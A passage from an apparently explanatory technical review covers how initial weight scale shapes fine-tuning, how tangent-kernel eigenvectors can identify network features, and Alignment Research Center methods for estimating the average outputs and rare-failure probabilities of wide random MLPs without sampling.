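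In the bottom row, pretraining does not affect fine-tuning, as in Yang and Hu's kernel limit. When the initial weights are small, the network reuses directions from pretraining most readily if its hidden weights started larger than its output weights, but it has only a weak bias towards using few of them. Starting with larger output weights reverses both effects.

Anguita and colleagues prove that this tension is unavoidable in their model. If the cost grows locally as |β_i|^p and falls as |b_i|^(−q), then p lies between 1 and 2, q lies between 0 and 1, and p − q is at least 1. The strongest possible dependence on pretraining, q = 1, therefore requires p = 2, the squared penalty of lazy training.

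The best compromise depends on the tasks. Anguita and colleagues considered a pretraining task that used 10% of the directions. When the new task used all of those directions, a lower λ made fine-tuning worse. When it used only a tenth of them, a lower λ helped, because the network had to select a few old features and ignore the rest. A lower λ could also help when the tasks overlapped completely but pretraining had too few examples to learn its task well, because fine-tuning could then correct the remaining errors. The team calculated the error curves with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and simulations agreed.

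Anguita and colleagues also pretrained ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Shrinking the initial weights of the earlier layers relative to the last ones improved accuracy after fine-tuning, while enlarging all the weights reduced it. Shrinking the classifier after pretraining helped at intermediate numbers of examples. The differences between individual settings were not always consistent, and the experiments did not control how many features the tasks shared. But the direction of the effect matches the theory and Kunin and colleagues' earlier finding that small initial weights in the early layers promote feature learning.

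### Tangent kernels as a way to find features

Interpretability researchers want to identify the features inside a trained network. If kernel regression with the final tangent kernel matches the trained network, as it did for some image networks, the kernel's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues should contain most of what the network uses to make predictions. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2026) tests whether these eigenvectors correspond to recognisable features.

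In the simplest version of the method, each eigenvector has one entry per data point. A known feature can also be written as a vector whose entries record how strongly it is present in each data point. The cosine between the two vectors measures how well they match.

One test used a small network that had to reproduce 50 input features after passing them through 10 or 40 hidden neurons. A network with fewer neurons than features can store several features in overlapping combinations of neurons, which makes them hard to find by inspecting single neurons. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the fiftieth, and the leading 50 eigenvectors matched the features almost one to one. This match required reweighting the outputs by a power of each feature's importance in the loss, and Lin chose the power by inspecting the results. Each feature also had its own output, so the kernel already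 contained a separate block for each feature.

Modular addition is a stronger test because the useful features are waves that do not appear explicitly in the inputs or outputs. Lin trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 29. Its kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of one group matched waves in each input number separately, and those of the other matched waves in the sum and difference of the two numbers.

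The group for the separate numbers was already present at initialisation, so its presence alone is not evidence of learning. The group for sums and differences appeared at about epoch 90, when the network suddenly began to answer unseen questions correctly. Restricting the kernel to one layer's weights also showed which layer produced the waves in the separate numbers. In a one-layer transformer trained on the same kind of task, the leading eigenvectors for several layers matched the frequencies that the network had come to use in each training run.

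Lin knew the correct features beforehand in all three cases. Finding unknown features in a large model would require computing a much larger kernel and interpreting its eigenvectors without a list of known features to compare them with.

### Estimating average outputs without sampling

The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, uses random networks in its attempt to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of running the network on many inputs. The main application would be estimating the probability of rare failures. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to observe it. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate the three probabilities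 separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply them.

For a two-layer ReLU network with standard Gaussian inputs, the average output has an exact formula. Each w_r · x is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖w_r‖, so

E[f(x)] = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r ‖w_r‖ / √(2π).

This holds whether or not the weights have been trained. The difficulty arises when another non-linear function follows, in a second hidden layer or at the output, because that function's average depends on the whole distribution of its input, not just the mean.

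In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues approximate these distributions layer by layer in MLPs (fully connected networks). They describe each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm starts from the known input distribution, updates the cumulants at each layer and ignores those above a chosen order K.

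The covariance between two different neurons is only about 1/√m, so dropping its higher powers adds little error in a wide network. The variance of a single neuron does not shrink with width and needs more careful treatment. The squared error fell as m^(−K) with corrections for repeated neurons and for odd K, but without them it did not fall as the networks widened.

For polynomial activations and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order m/ε², if ε² is at most of order 1/m². Sampling takes time of order m²/ε² to reach the same error. For m = 256 and ε² = 1/m², ignoring constants, their algorithm takes about 17 million operations and sampling takes about 4.3 billion.

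In experiments with random ReLU networks of width 256, the advantage shrank as depth increased. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms were often slower in running time because Wu and colleagues had not optimised the code.

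The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, which turns the average output into a probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

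They also trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by gradient descent on the estimated error, without drawing samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) treats random networks as the "base case" of a planned induction, in which the algorithm would update its estimate at each training step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so the algorithm would need extra information about which ones to keep.

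*Competing with sampling* describes the organisation's first attempt at trained networks, which reverses the fixed-output model. Gradient descent trains only the output weights, while the single, very wide hidden layer keeps its random weights. Another activation follows the output, so the formula for the mean is not enough. Discarding high-order cumulants is also no longer safe, because trained output weights can combine the neurons in a way that makes those cumulants large.

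The proposed method instead approximates the output before its final activation by a polynomial in the inputs. The algorithm is given tables of the polynomial's coefficients as additional information. The researchers believe they could compute these tables alongside training. The algorithm then calculates the output's cumulants from an infinite sum of products of the tables. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, direct computation can approximate this sum. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, the researchers had made only partial progress in 2025.

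The Alignment Research Center calls this case "ultimately a fairly narrow setting". It suggests further work on deeper networks, hidden layers about as wide as the input, other input distributions and training both layers. Even a lazily trained network with a fixed output layer falls outside the setting, because its hidden weights are no longer independent random draws.
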